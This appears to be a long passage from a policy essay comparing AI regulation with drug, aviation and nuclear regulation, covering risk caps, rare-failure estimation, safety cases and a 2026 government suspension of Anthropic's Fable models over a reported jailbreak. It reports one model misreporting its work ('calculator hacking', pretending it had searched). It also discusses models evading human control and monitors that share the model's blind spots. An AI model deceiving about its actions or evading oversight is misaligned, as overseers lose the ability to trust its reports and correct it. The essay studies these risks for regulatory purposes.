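The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that vaccinated children can pass to people around them. This often helps by immunising some of those people, but very rarely the virus regains its ability to paralyse. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the vaccine caused about eight cases of paralysis a year in the United States, some of them in people who had merely been near a vaccinated child. The natural virus had already stopped spreading there, and in 2000 the country switched completely to an injected vaccine that cannot spread.

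Congress set up a compensation fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, paid for by a tax of 75 cents a dose, which is higher for vaccines that protect against more than one disease. The fund covers people who caught polio from someone else's vaccine, and they don't have to prove negligence.

Testosterone gel is the simplest case. In 2009 the FDA received reports of serious side effects in children who had touched a patient's treated skin. It required a prominent warning and clearer instructions as part of a risk programme, which the National Academies describe as the agency's first designed only to protect someone other than the patient. The agency could act quickly because it knew who was getting hurt and how, and patients could prevent the harm by following instructions.

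### Opioids and a wider benefit-risk judgment

Opioids are much harder to regulate, because patients give away or sell their tablets and relatives steal them, which regulators call "diversion". In 2012 the FDA's advisers voted 11–2 against Zohydro ER, a long-acting opioid. They agreed that it met the agency's standards for safety and efficacy but worried about misuse. The FDA approved it anyway in 2013, judging that the benefits outweighed the risks for patients who would be "properly, thoughtfully and carefully prescribed" the drug. Brillient's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the FDA commissioned, describes the decision.

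By then the FDA was already considering misuse, but its judgment still centred on the patient. In 2016 it asked the National Academies for advice. Their 2017 study said that the benefit-risk judgment for opioids should explicitly include:

- effects on the patient's household and community, including family well-being, crime and unemployment
- diversion of prescription opioids
- effects on the markets for other opioids, both legal and illegal, and the risk that users move to heroin
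- groups of people and parts of the country where the balance of benefit and risk may differ

A drug's market effects could reverse an approval decision. In one of the study's examples, a new opioid causes 500 overdose deaths a year but prevents 5,000 deaths from other opioids, so approving it might be excellent policy. A placebo-controlled trial could not reveal this. The National Academies therefore suggested asking household members about harm during trials and collecting evidence from sources such as online forums. They also wanted the FDA to explore a common unit for all outcomes, such as quality-adjusted years of life. They admitted that much of the data was poor, but thought the agency should not leave out important harms just because they were hard to quantify.

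Some OxyContin users had switched to another opioid, Opana ER. After a crush-resistant version of Opana ER replaced the original, people who could no longer snort the drug began injecting it, and shared needles and other equipment led to outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C. In March 2017 the FDA's advisers voted 18–8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, and in June the agency asked the maker to stop selling it. This was the first time the FDA had tried to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the consequences of abuse.

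Brillient lists this request among the steps that carried out the study's advice, but the FDA made it a month before the study came out. In American Pharmaceutical Review's *Statement from FDA Commissioner on Pain Management, Prescription Opioid Abuse*, the commissioner said many of the recommendations were in areas where the agency had already made commitments.

Congress confirmed in 2018 that the FDA may consider misuse when it approves or withdraws controlled drugs. In its draft guidance *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019), the agency said it would count risks to "both patients and nonpatients", such as children and visitors in the patient's home. The draft treats opioids as an exception, since the FDA generally assesses a drug in the context of its labeled use.

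The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "woefully inadequate" in its *Comments on the FDA’s Draft Guidance for Industry* because the draft didn't tell companies what specific evidence to collect. Brillient also found that it lacked detail on how to measure the public health effects it described. The FDA's web page for the guidance, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026), still marks it as a draft that is not for implementation.

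Measuring harm to people who never used the product is the deeper problem. The FDA helped build SOURCE, a simulation of how people move between opioid misuse, addiction, treatment and overdose. In 2023 it still left out counterfeit pills and drugs other than opioids, although more than 60% of opioid-related deaths in 2018 involved another kind of drug. Experts also disagree about the effects of past decisions. FDA researchers found no evidence that the OxyContin reformulation had increased heroin use, contrary to the studies by Alpert, Evans and their colleagues.

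Drug law therefore allows the FDA to count harm to outsiders, but the agency has done so late and with difficulty, even with years of data on prescriptions and overdoses. In 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, called the deaths of almost a million Americans in the opioid epidemic a cardinal failure of public health and said the FDA still needed to modernise its approval process. An AI regulator would start with far less data, and harm to outsiders would be its main concern from the beginning.

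### When nobody can ask the people at risk

Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would rule out driving, flying and most of ordinary life. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong individual rights, acknowledged this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If injuring someone violates their rights, it is unclear how high the risk of injury must be before imposing it violates them too. Philosophers and lawyers have since looked for a substitute for individual consent.

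Elected institutions could consent on everyone's behalf. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that how much risk to accept is partly an ethical question, so experts have no special authority to settle it and the people exposed should take part in the decision. Congress could publicly set a limit on the risk from AI, and voters could remove members who set it badly.

Many of the people at risk can't vote in American elections. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argues that if everyone a decision might affect had a say in it, almost everyone in the world would have a vote on almost everything. Even among voters, a majority can accept a risk that falls mostly on a minority.

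Another possibility is to let developers take risks if they pay for the damage. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) makes the economic argument that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost and so have a reason to prevent it. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would give developers such a reason. Nozick objected that if anyone may harm others for a price, people will live in fear, and those who escape injury won't be compensated for their fear.

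A company also can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion, so liability gives it about a hundredth of the incentive it should have. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests charging extra damages in smaller cases where a company had risked a disaster too large to pay for. That would help if smaller cases came before the disaster. A fund like the one for vaccines could pay victims faster than a court, but financing it with a flat tax would charge careful and careless developers the same.

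Other writers ask whether the risks and benefits are fairly shared. Drivers endanger one another to roughly the same degree, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. George Fletcher (1972) argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that people who impose greater risks on others than others impose on them owe compensation, as a pilot does to people on the ground. Sven Ove Hansson (2003) set a stricter test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

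Hansson's test best explains what is wrong with killing ten strangers to save 300 users. A developer might pass it if the strangers also gained, for example from cheaper medicines. But developers can promise future benefits to almost anyone, and a regulator could hardly check whether a particular farmer in Kenya was better off overall. Under a strict reading of the test, one person who gains nothing could block a model that helps millions.

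A cap on the risk to any one person would avoid some of these comparisons. T. M. Scanlon offers a reason for such a cap in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that we must be able to justify a rule to each person separately, so small gains for many people can't simply outweigh a terrible loss for one. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that the limit of tolerable risk for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from an industrial activity. It considers a 1 in a million chance per year broadly acceptable.

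A cap on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people bear it. A yearly risk of death of one in a million, imposed on eight billion people, means 8,000 expected deaths a year, perhaps for a trivial benefit. If 100 developers each imposed the maximum risk, everyone's yearly risk would rise to about 1 in 10,000. Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI model anywhere near that precisely.

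A combination of these ideas looks more promising than any one alone. A legislature could cap the risk of the gravest harms and leave smaller harms to liability, where victims survive to sue and companies can afford to pay. The cap should cover risks to people abroad, because they have no vote on it and would struggle to sue.

### How much risk the public accepts

A legislature choosing a cap would want to know what risks people are willing to accept. The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer this from accident statistics in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from imposed ones with similar benefits. But when Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), many considered the current risks of most activities too high. Accident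 statistics may therefore include risks that people put up with because they have no say in them.

Surveys suggest that Americans are cautious about AI. In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI, either altogether or until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

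The institute campaigns for such restrictions, but Gallup's result is consistent with its survey. Neither survey gives a regulator a number to use, because Gallup didn't specify how much slower development would be, and no developer could prove that a model carries no risk.

People also disagree about how large the risk is. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range when the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question beforehand. The audience had chosen to attend, so it doesn't represent the public, and estimating a risk is different from accepting it. Still, voters have nothing for AI comparable to the clinical trial figures available to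 a patient considering cisplatin.

Researchers could estimate how much extra safety people want when a risk falls on someone who can't refuse it. They could give all respondents the same figures and ask them to choose between two policies. One might release a medical AI model now, saving 500 lives in the first year but with a 1% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 bystanders. The other might delay release by a year and cut that chance to 0.1%. Researchers would then vary the numbers and whether the respondent is a likely user or a bystander. The survey would need to cover several countries, including some with few users of the model. A legislature could use the results to set a cap on the risk, but they would not amount to consent from the people who had rejected it.

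## Rare side effects compared with a single catastrophe

A cap on the risk from AI would help only if someone could tell whether a model was below it. Drug regulators have a smaller version of this problem, because many widely used drugs kill a few of the people who take them and trials are often too small to show how many. Regulators still approve these drugs if the benefits are large enough, partly because the deaths come one at a time. Doctors can report the deaths and epidemiologists can count them, so the regulator can change the label or stop sales before the total gets very high.

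### Two products that went wrong after approval

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In earlier trials of several rotavirus vaccines, some infants had developed intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, it affected 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance. RotaShield went on sale with intussusception listed as a possible side effect, and officials encouraged doctors to report any cases.

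By 7 July 1999, 15 reports had come in after about 1.5 million doses, and CDC (1999) recommended a pause. Investigators then found the risk was 20 to 30 times higher than normal in the two weeks after the first dose. Overall, the vaccine caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants. Its manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it in October. Iskander, Haber and colleagues reported no vaccine-related cases among children vaccinated after 16 July.

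The trials had little chance of settling the question, because only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before it went on sale. At the rate CDC later estimated, that group would have had about one extra case, and quite possibly none.

Stopping the vaccine would also cause harm, because some unvaccinated infants would get rotavirus. A case study by the National Academies treats the withdrawal as a choice between two sets of health consequences. American doctors could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by giving fluids. The choice would have been harder in poorer countries, where the virus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year.

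Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, left the market and later returned. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for multiple sclerosis in November 2004, after one-year results showed 66% fewer relapses than with a placebo. Three months later, the FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)* announced that the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, had halted sales. Two patients in a long-term trial had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), an often fatal or disabling brain infection, and one had died. A third case soon emerged. Nobody had seen PML in the trials before approval, by which time about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for at least a year.

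Doctors re-examined the trial patients and found no more cases, and in June 2006 the FDA let sales resume with restrictions. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could supply the drug, and only to enrolled patients, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*. Each patient needed a brain scan before starting and regular check-ups afterwards.

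*Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) reports that PML had affected 3.43 of every 1,000 natalizumab patients worldwide by February 2024. Doctors still prescribe the drug because it works well and a blood test can identify who is most at risk. The risk is about 1 in 10,000 for patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML, and 1 in 113 for those with high antibody levels after two to four years of treatment. Researchers could calculate these risks only because there were cases to study.

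### The rule of three

A trial that finds no cases of a side effect still puts a limit on how common it can be. If each of *n* patients independently has a chance *p* of the side effect, the chance that none of them gets it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has the side effect, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The earlier limit of 1 in 375 for Journavx comes from the same rule.

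Now suppose Larch, the hypothetical hosted model, completes 100,000 test runs without a dangerous failure. The limit on its failure rate is then 3 in 100,000. If people use Larch a billion times a day, the tests haven't ruled out 30,000 dangerous failures a day. A billion is a modest assumption, since *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) says that language models receive billions of queries a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion runs without a dangerous failure.

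The true number of failures might be zero, and for many kinds of failure a regulator could accept that uncertainty. If Larch gave 30,000 people a day the wrong dose of a painkiller, somebody would notice and the provider could correct it, much as the CDC stopped RotaShield. Correcting failures after release doesn't work if a single failure could start an epidemic.

### Why the limit can be wrong

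The rule of three set too low an upper limit on the risk of PML, a brain infection, from natalizumab. No cases in 1,100 patients gave a limit of 2.7 per 1,000, but the eventual rate was 3.43 per 1,000. Though the calculation was correct, the risk rises the longer patients take the drug. The FDA had approved it on one year's results, so the trials did not represent later patients, who took it for longer.

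The way people use an AI model can differ from its tests much more than this. Angell and colleagues had one model reword harmful requests, without trying to get around any safeguards, and measured how other models responded. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. Ordinary users phrase things differently, and attackers can keep trying until they find a wording that works.

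Test runs may not be independent either. Larch's 100,000 runs might consist of 1,000 prompts repeated 100 times each. If Larch nearly always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the runs amount to about 1,000 independent trials. The limit is then 3 in 1,000, or three million failures a day. Repeating prompts is still useful, because some prompts produce a failure only rarely. When Angell and colleagues took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

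A third problem is that every copy of a model has the same flaws. Patients' bodies differ, so a drug's side effects are usually spread out over time. Suppose a million businesses each run a copy of Larch, and each copy has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about 10,000 businesses will have one each year, give or take a few hundred. If all the failures share one cause, there are none in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all million businesses have one at once. The average is the same, but a year without failures is much weaker evidence of safety in the second case, because the million copies amount to one observation.

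Most real failures fall between rare side effects and a single catastrophe, though ordinary software has already come close to the latter. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testing each model three billion times is impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer runs. Angell and colleagues estimated harmful-answer rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many. Their method requires access to the model's weights.

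Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small set of queries to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They tested the approach on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the original. At that ratio, forecasts from 100,000 runs would cover 100 million, which is less than two and a half hours of Larch's use. The forecasts also assume that people will keep asking the same kinds of question, and attackers have good reason not to.

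Researchers can estimate the probability of much rarer events in small models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) did this for events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the test whose results were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Its estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate in 95% of repeated attempts. But the larger of the two models had only about 2.6 billion weights, and the researchers had to name each event in advance and keep the prompt fixed.

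Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that estimates for the rarest events can be systematically biased or collapse to zero. A false zero would be especially dangerous for a regulator because it looks like evidence of safety. More recently, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, improved on ordinary sampling for both small and large models without training a second model to help.

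OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They compared these forecasts with what happened after release, analysing about 1.3 million conversations in all. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

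The forecast for GPT-5.4 was furthest off on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For many other kinds of misbehaviour, the forecast was no better than assuming the rate would stay the same, though it did better where the rate changed a lot.

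The simulated conversations looked realistic. A model asked to identify tests flagged about 5% of both the simulated and the real conversations, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs in each set of traditional tests. Outsiders could run similar simulations using public chat records, though their forecasts would be less accurate. A regulator could therefore require such forecasts and check them after release, which would gradually show whose forecasts to trust. But Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

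A harder trial would show whether any of these methods could support an approval decision. Researchers could train a large model to do something harmless but odd about once in 100 million conversations, then ask testers who don't know what the behaviour is to find it and estimate its rate. If the testers failed, a low estimate for the dangers they had thought of would be little evidence that dangers they had not thought of were also rare.

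### Averages and disasters that happen once

Regulators often compare risks by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A drug that kills one in 10,000 of its million users each year has an expected loss of 100 deaths a year. So does an AI model with a one in ten million chance each year of killing a billion people. But the drug kills about 100 people every year, while the model will almost certainly kill nobody in a given year but could kill a billion.

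The difference matters most when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the drug and the model are each ten times as dangerous as the regulator thought. The drug will kill about 1,000 people in the first year, and somebody will probably notice. The model's expected loss is also 1,000 deaths, but there will almost certainly be no deaths to notice. Now suppose the model also saves 500 lives a year. A regulator going by expected loss should approve it if the annual chance of disaster is one in ten million and refuse it if the chance is one in a million. The decision depends on a probability that nobody can check, and a mistake can't be reversed.

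Under the deep uncertainty Frank Knight described, a regulator has no probabilities from which to calculate expected harm. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with disaster insurance, where whole industries model the combined effects of hurricanes and tornadoes. They also mention Nassim Taleb's "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that could happen. Asking experts doesn't settle the probabilities. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe was more than three times the median, so the choice of average could change a regulator's decision.

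The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* defines catastrophic risk without giving a probability. Such a risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping someone develop or release a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or by evading human control.

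The words "single incident" exclude harms that accumulate case by case, like a drug's side effects. If a model's bad medical advice killed 1,000 people separately over a year, the definition would not cover their deaths. That is sensible if another law deals with such deaths. The bigger problem is that the bill's benefit-risk test depends on the probability of a catastrophe, but the bill gives no method for estimating it. The bill also puts an accident that injures 51 people in the same category as one that kills a billion.

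### Why an imagined disaster is not enough

If nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, a regulator might plan for the worst case. Carpenter and Ezell reject strict rules based only on a frightening scenario, and they say that anyone who imagines such a scenario should also consider how people would respond. A story about an engineered virus, for example, should include quarantines and new vaccines.

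The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strict precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator can imagine an AI model helping to start a pandemic, but also the same model designing a vaccine that would stop one. If an imagined disaster were enough to rule out an option, the regulator could neither approve the model nor refuse it.

When a regulator can't estimate how likely a disaster is, it has good reason to ask for evidence about the steps that would lead to one. If a trial shows that novices can make a harmless virus with a model's help but not without it, the regulator has evidence for one important step toward an epidemic. A scenario deserves less weight if nobody has found evidence for any of its steps. It shouldn't be ignored, though, since the evidence may be missing only because nobody has run the tests.

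### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other regulators do set target rates for disasters. Under American and European aviation standards, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Such figures can be optimistic. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores in roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 years, although only Three Mile Island is in the US.

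Engineers estimate the risk of a catastrophic failure by measuring how often an aircraft's parts fail and combining the rates, rather than by flying the aircraft for a billion hours. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't hold if one fault can disable both systems, so aviation rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The software involved in both 737 MAX crashes relied on one sensor at a time.

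An AI developer might try a similar calculation. Suppose Larch attempts something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, and a monitoring program misses 1% of those attempts. If the two failures are independent, one dangerous action in a million tasks gets through. If the monitor is another copy of Larch with the same blind spots, it could miss nearly all the attempts, and the rate would stay close to one in 10,000.

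A regulator can't yet verify a one-in-a-billion limit for an AI model, so writing one into law would mostly produce doubtful calculations. The rule against single failures is more useful because inspectors can apply it without knowing the probability of disaster. They could ask what would stop a dangerous action if the model's own refusals failed, and whether the same flaw could also defeat the backup. For example, if an agent could order synthetic DNA, the regulator could require a trained person at the supplier to approve each order, instead of leaving the check to another copy of the model.

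## Burden of proof and monitoring after release

A rule against single failures is useful only if somebody has to show that the backups work. Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company before it sells a drug, and the FDA then looks for harms that the trials missed. Even people who think AI models have little in common with medicines often want to keep both parts of this system.

### Three demands in one phrase

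Putting the burden of proof on developers can mean that they must produce the evidence, that they must show a model is safe rather than the government having to show it is dangerous, or that their evidence must be strong. A law can make one of these demands without the others. For example, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the largest developers to hire outside assessors, but the Commerce Secretary would still have had to prove that a model was dangerous.

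To show that its drug works, a company needs "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies. To show that the drug is safe, it must run adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable". The safety wording would suit AI, because developers would have to use a better way of testing models as soon as it was reasonable to do so, without a new law.

Congress reversed the burden of proof for dietary supplements in 1994. A company can sell most supplements without proving that they are safe, and the FDA has to show a significant or unreasonable risk before it can ban one. This can take years. The FDA proposed dose limits for ephedra, a herbal stimulant taken for weight loss, in 1997, but withdrew most of the proposal in 2000 after congressional auditors criticised its evidence. It banned ephedra in 2004. By then it had linked about 155 deaths to the herb, though the evidence didn't prove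 that ephedra had caused all of them. If ephedra had been a new drug, the same gaps in the evidence would have kept it off the market.

The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests leave a 30% chance that Larch, the hypothetical hosted model from earlier, has a dangerous ability. If the developer must be 95% sure that Larch is safe, it can't release the model, but if the government must show Larch is more likely than not to be dangerous, it can't stop the release. For any estimate between 5% and 50%, whoever has the burden of proof loses. Given the state of AI testing, many frontier models probably fall in that range.

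Drug law shifts part of the burden of proof to the FDA once a drug is on sale. To withdraw an approval over safety, the FDA must first produce new evidence that raises serious doubts, and the company must then show that the drug is safe. In an emergency, the health secretary can suspend an approval immediately by finding an "imminent hazard". A secretary has done this only once, in 1977, for the diabetes drug phenformin. The July FRONTIER bill's test of "imminent catastrophic risk" closely resembles the "imminent hazard" test. But the bill would have made this kind of emergency power the main way to stop a model, while drug law keeps it as a backup for cases where approval has failed.

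One practical reason to make AI developers produce the evidence is that they have the weights, the usage records and the staff. Nobody can prove a model harmless, which is the usual objection, but a regulator can ask for proof of something narrower, such as that Larch doesn't help novices make a virus. It can also ask for stronger proof when a mistake would be permanent, as with open weights.

### A safety case instead of a drug application

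The FDA tells drug companies in some detail what an application must contain. Nobody could write an equally good list for AI models yet. A safety case doesn't require one, because the developer chooses how to argue that its model is safe and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

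The argument starts from a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. Larch's developer might claim that, for the next 12 months, the hosted model will not materially help people without laboratory training make a dangerous virus. The developer would then divide the claim into parts and offer evidence for each.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Larch gives novices little extra help, even without safeguards | A randomised laboratory trial | The trial was too small, or a later scaffold makes Larch more useful |
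| The safeguards stop people from getting dangerous help | Attacks by an outside team | Somebody finds a method that the team didn't |
| The provider notices attempts that succeed | Planted attempts from dummy accounts | Real attackers spread their questions over many accounts |
| The provider can cut off the attacker in time | A timed drill | The attacker already has the answer |

The regulator's confidence in a claim depends as much on how its parts fit together as on the evidence for each. Suppose a claim has four parts, the regulator is 80% confident of the first and 90% confident of each of the others, and errors in them are independent. If all four must be true, the regulator can be only 58% confident of the whole claim. If either the first part alone or the other three together would be enough, its confidence rises to about 95%. A drug application doesn't need this kind of structure,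 because a large trial measures the outcome more or less directly.

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, classify the arguments a developer can make that a model is safe. The simplest, and the easiest to test, is that the model isn't able to cause a catastrophe. Developers lose this argument as their models become more capable. They can then argue that outside controls would stop the model from causing one, or that it can be trusted not to try.

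A safety case can't prove that its list of dangers is complete. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the company that wrote the safety case had left more than 40% of the hazards "open", and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer that has already announced a launch date could easily write the same kind of safety case.

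A well-built argument also can't make up for weak measurements. The first part of Larch's case would rest on a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which was too small to rule out AI more than doubling novices' success rate. The regulator should therefore set an expiry date for the safety case and pay somebody to look for flaws in it, much as FDA statisticians rerun a company's analysis. It must also be able to refuse approval, because otherwise the safety case only explains a decision the developer has already made.

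### A veto without a public standard

In 2026 the United States tried nearly the reverse, in which the government could stop a model but developers didn't know what they had to prove. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

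*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May, about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned that voluntary review could harden into licensing. The earlier version gave the government 90 days.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government forced two models off the market. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone.

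The letter didn't explain the national-security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, but had offered only verbal evidence of it. Transformer reported that the tip apparently came from Amazon. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find.

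Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, and outsiders couldn't check its account because the government didn't publish its evidence. But the company made a good point about the standard for withdrawing a model. Before launch, testers including the American and British governments had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that narrower ones would exist. Withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would probably rule out every frontier model, and if the government used a different standard, developers couldn't know what it was.

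The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law a strained fit. It notes that the Trump administration had rescinded, in May 2025, a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable was back worldwide on 1 July. The shutdown had lasted 19 days. The law firm Spencer Fane noted that the commitments were only between Anthropic and the government, which left other developers uncertain where they stood. Businesses that depended on the models had received no notice and had no say.

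On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, though no law had required OpenAI to wait for clearance.

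In August the administration finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) outlined it, based on accounts from people who had attended briefings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either. Various officials take part in each review, and no single office is responsible.

That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the case for checking models before release. The government had just shown that it could withdraw a hosted model in an evening, but it can't recall open weights once they are published. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers also lose control of the weights at that point. The best defence of the exclusion is that closed models lead by several months, so new hacking abilities will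 usually appear in them first. That justifies starting with closed models, but not exempting an open model that catches up.

### How critics read the events of 2026

Commentators on the left and right have described the result as de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that what happened to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Its author, Adam Conner, worries that an administration that chooses trusted partners in secret could give its own party the newest models before an election and withhold them from the other party. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants it to disclose such decisions and defend them in court.

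Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare on 13 October. The framework was still secret, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner wrote both pieces, so they count as one opinion.

The libertarian Cato Institute offers a more independent second opinion, since it opposes FDA-style approval on principle. It calls the system licensing in disguise and complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to sell or safe enough to return. Fable came back with tighter safeguards and sent more requests to weaker models, but the public can't tell whether those changes fixed the problem that worried the government.

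Just Security, a law and policy site, published two quite different readings of the order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) praised it for starting with hacking, because a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't, but objected that review was voluntary, so a reckless developer could refuse. The article appeared in the week of the signing, but the government soon proved able to bind an unwilling developer.

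The dispute over Fable also makes hacking look less convenient as a threshold. Anthropic didn't deny that Fable had found the flaws, but said this didn't matter because other models could do the same. A benchmark can count the flaws a model finds, but somebody still has to decide how many are too many and which models to compare it with.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* finds the order's vagueness more worrying than its voluntary status. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model to themselves, so the public might never get it. Large developers may not mind if they expect to influence who counts as a partner.

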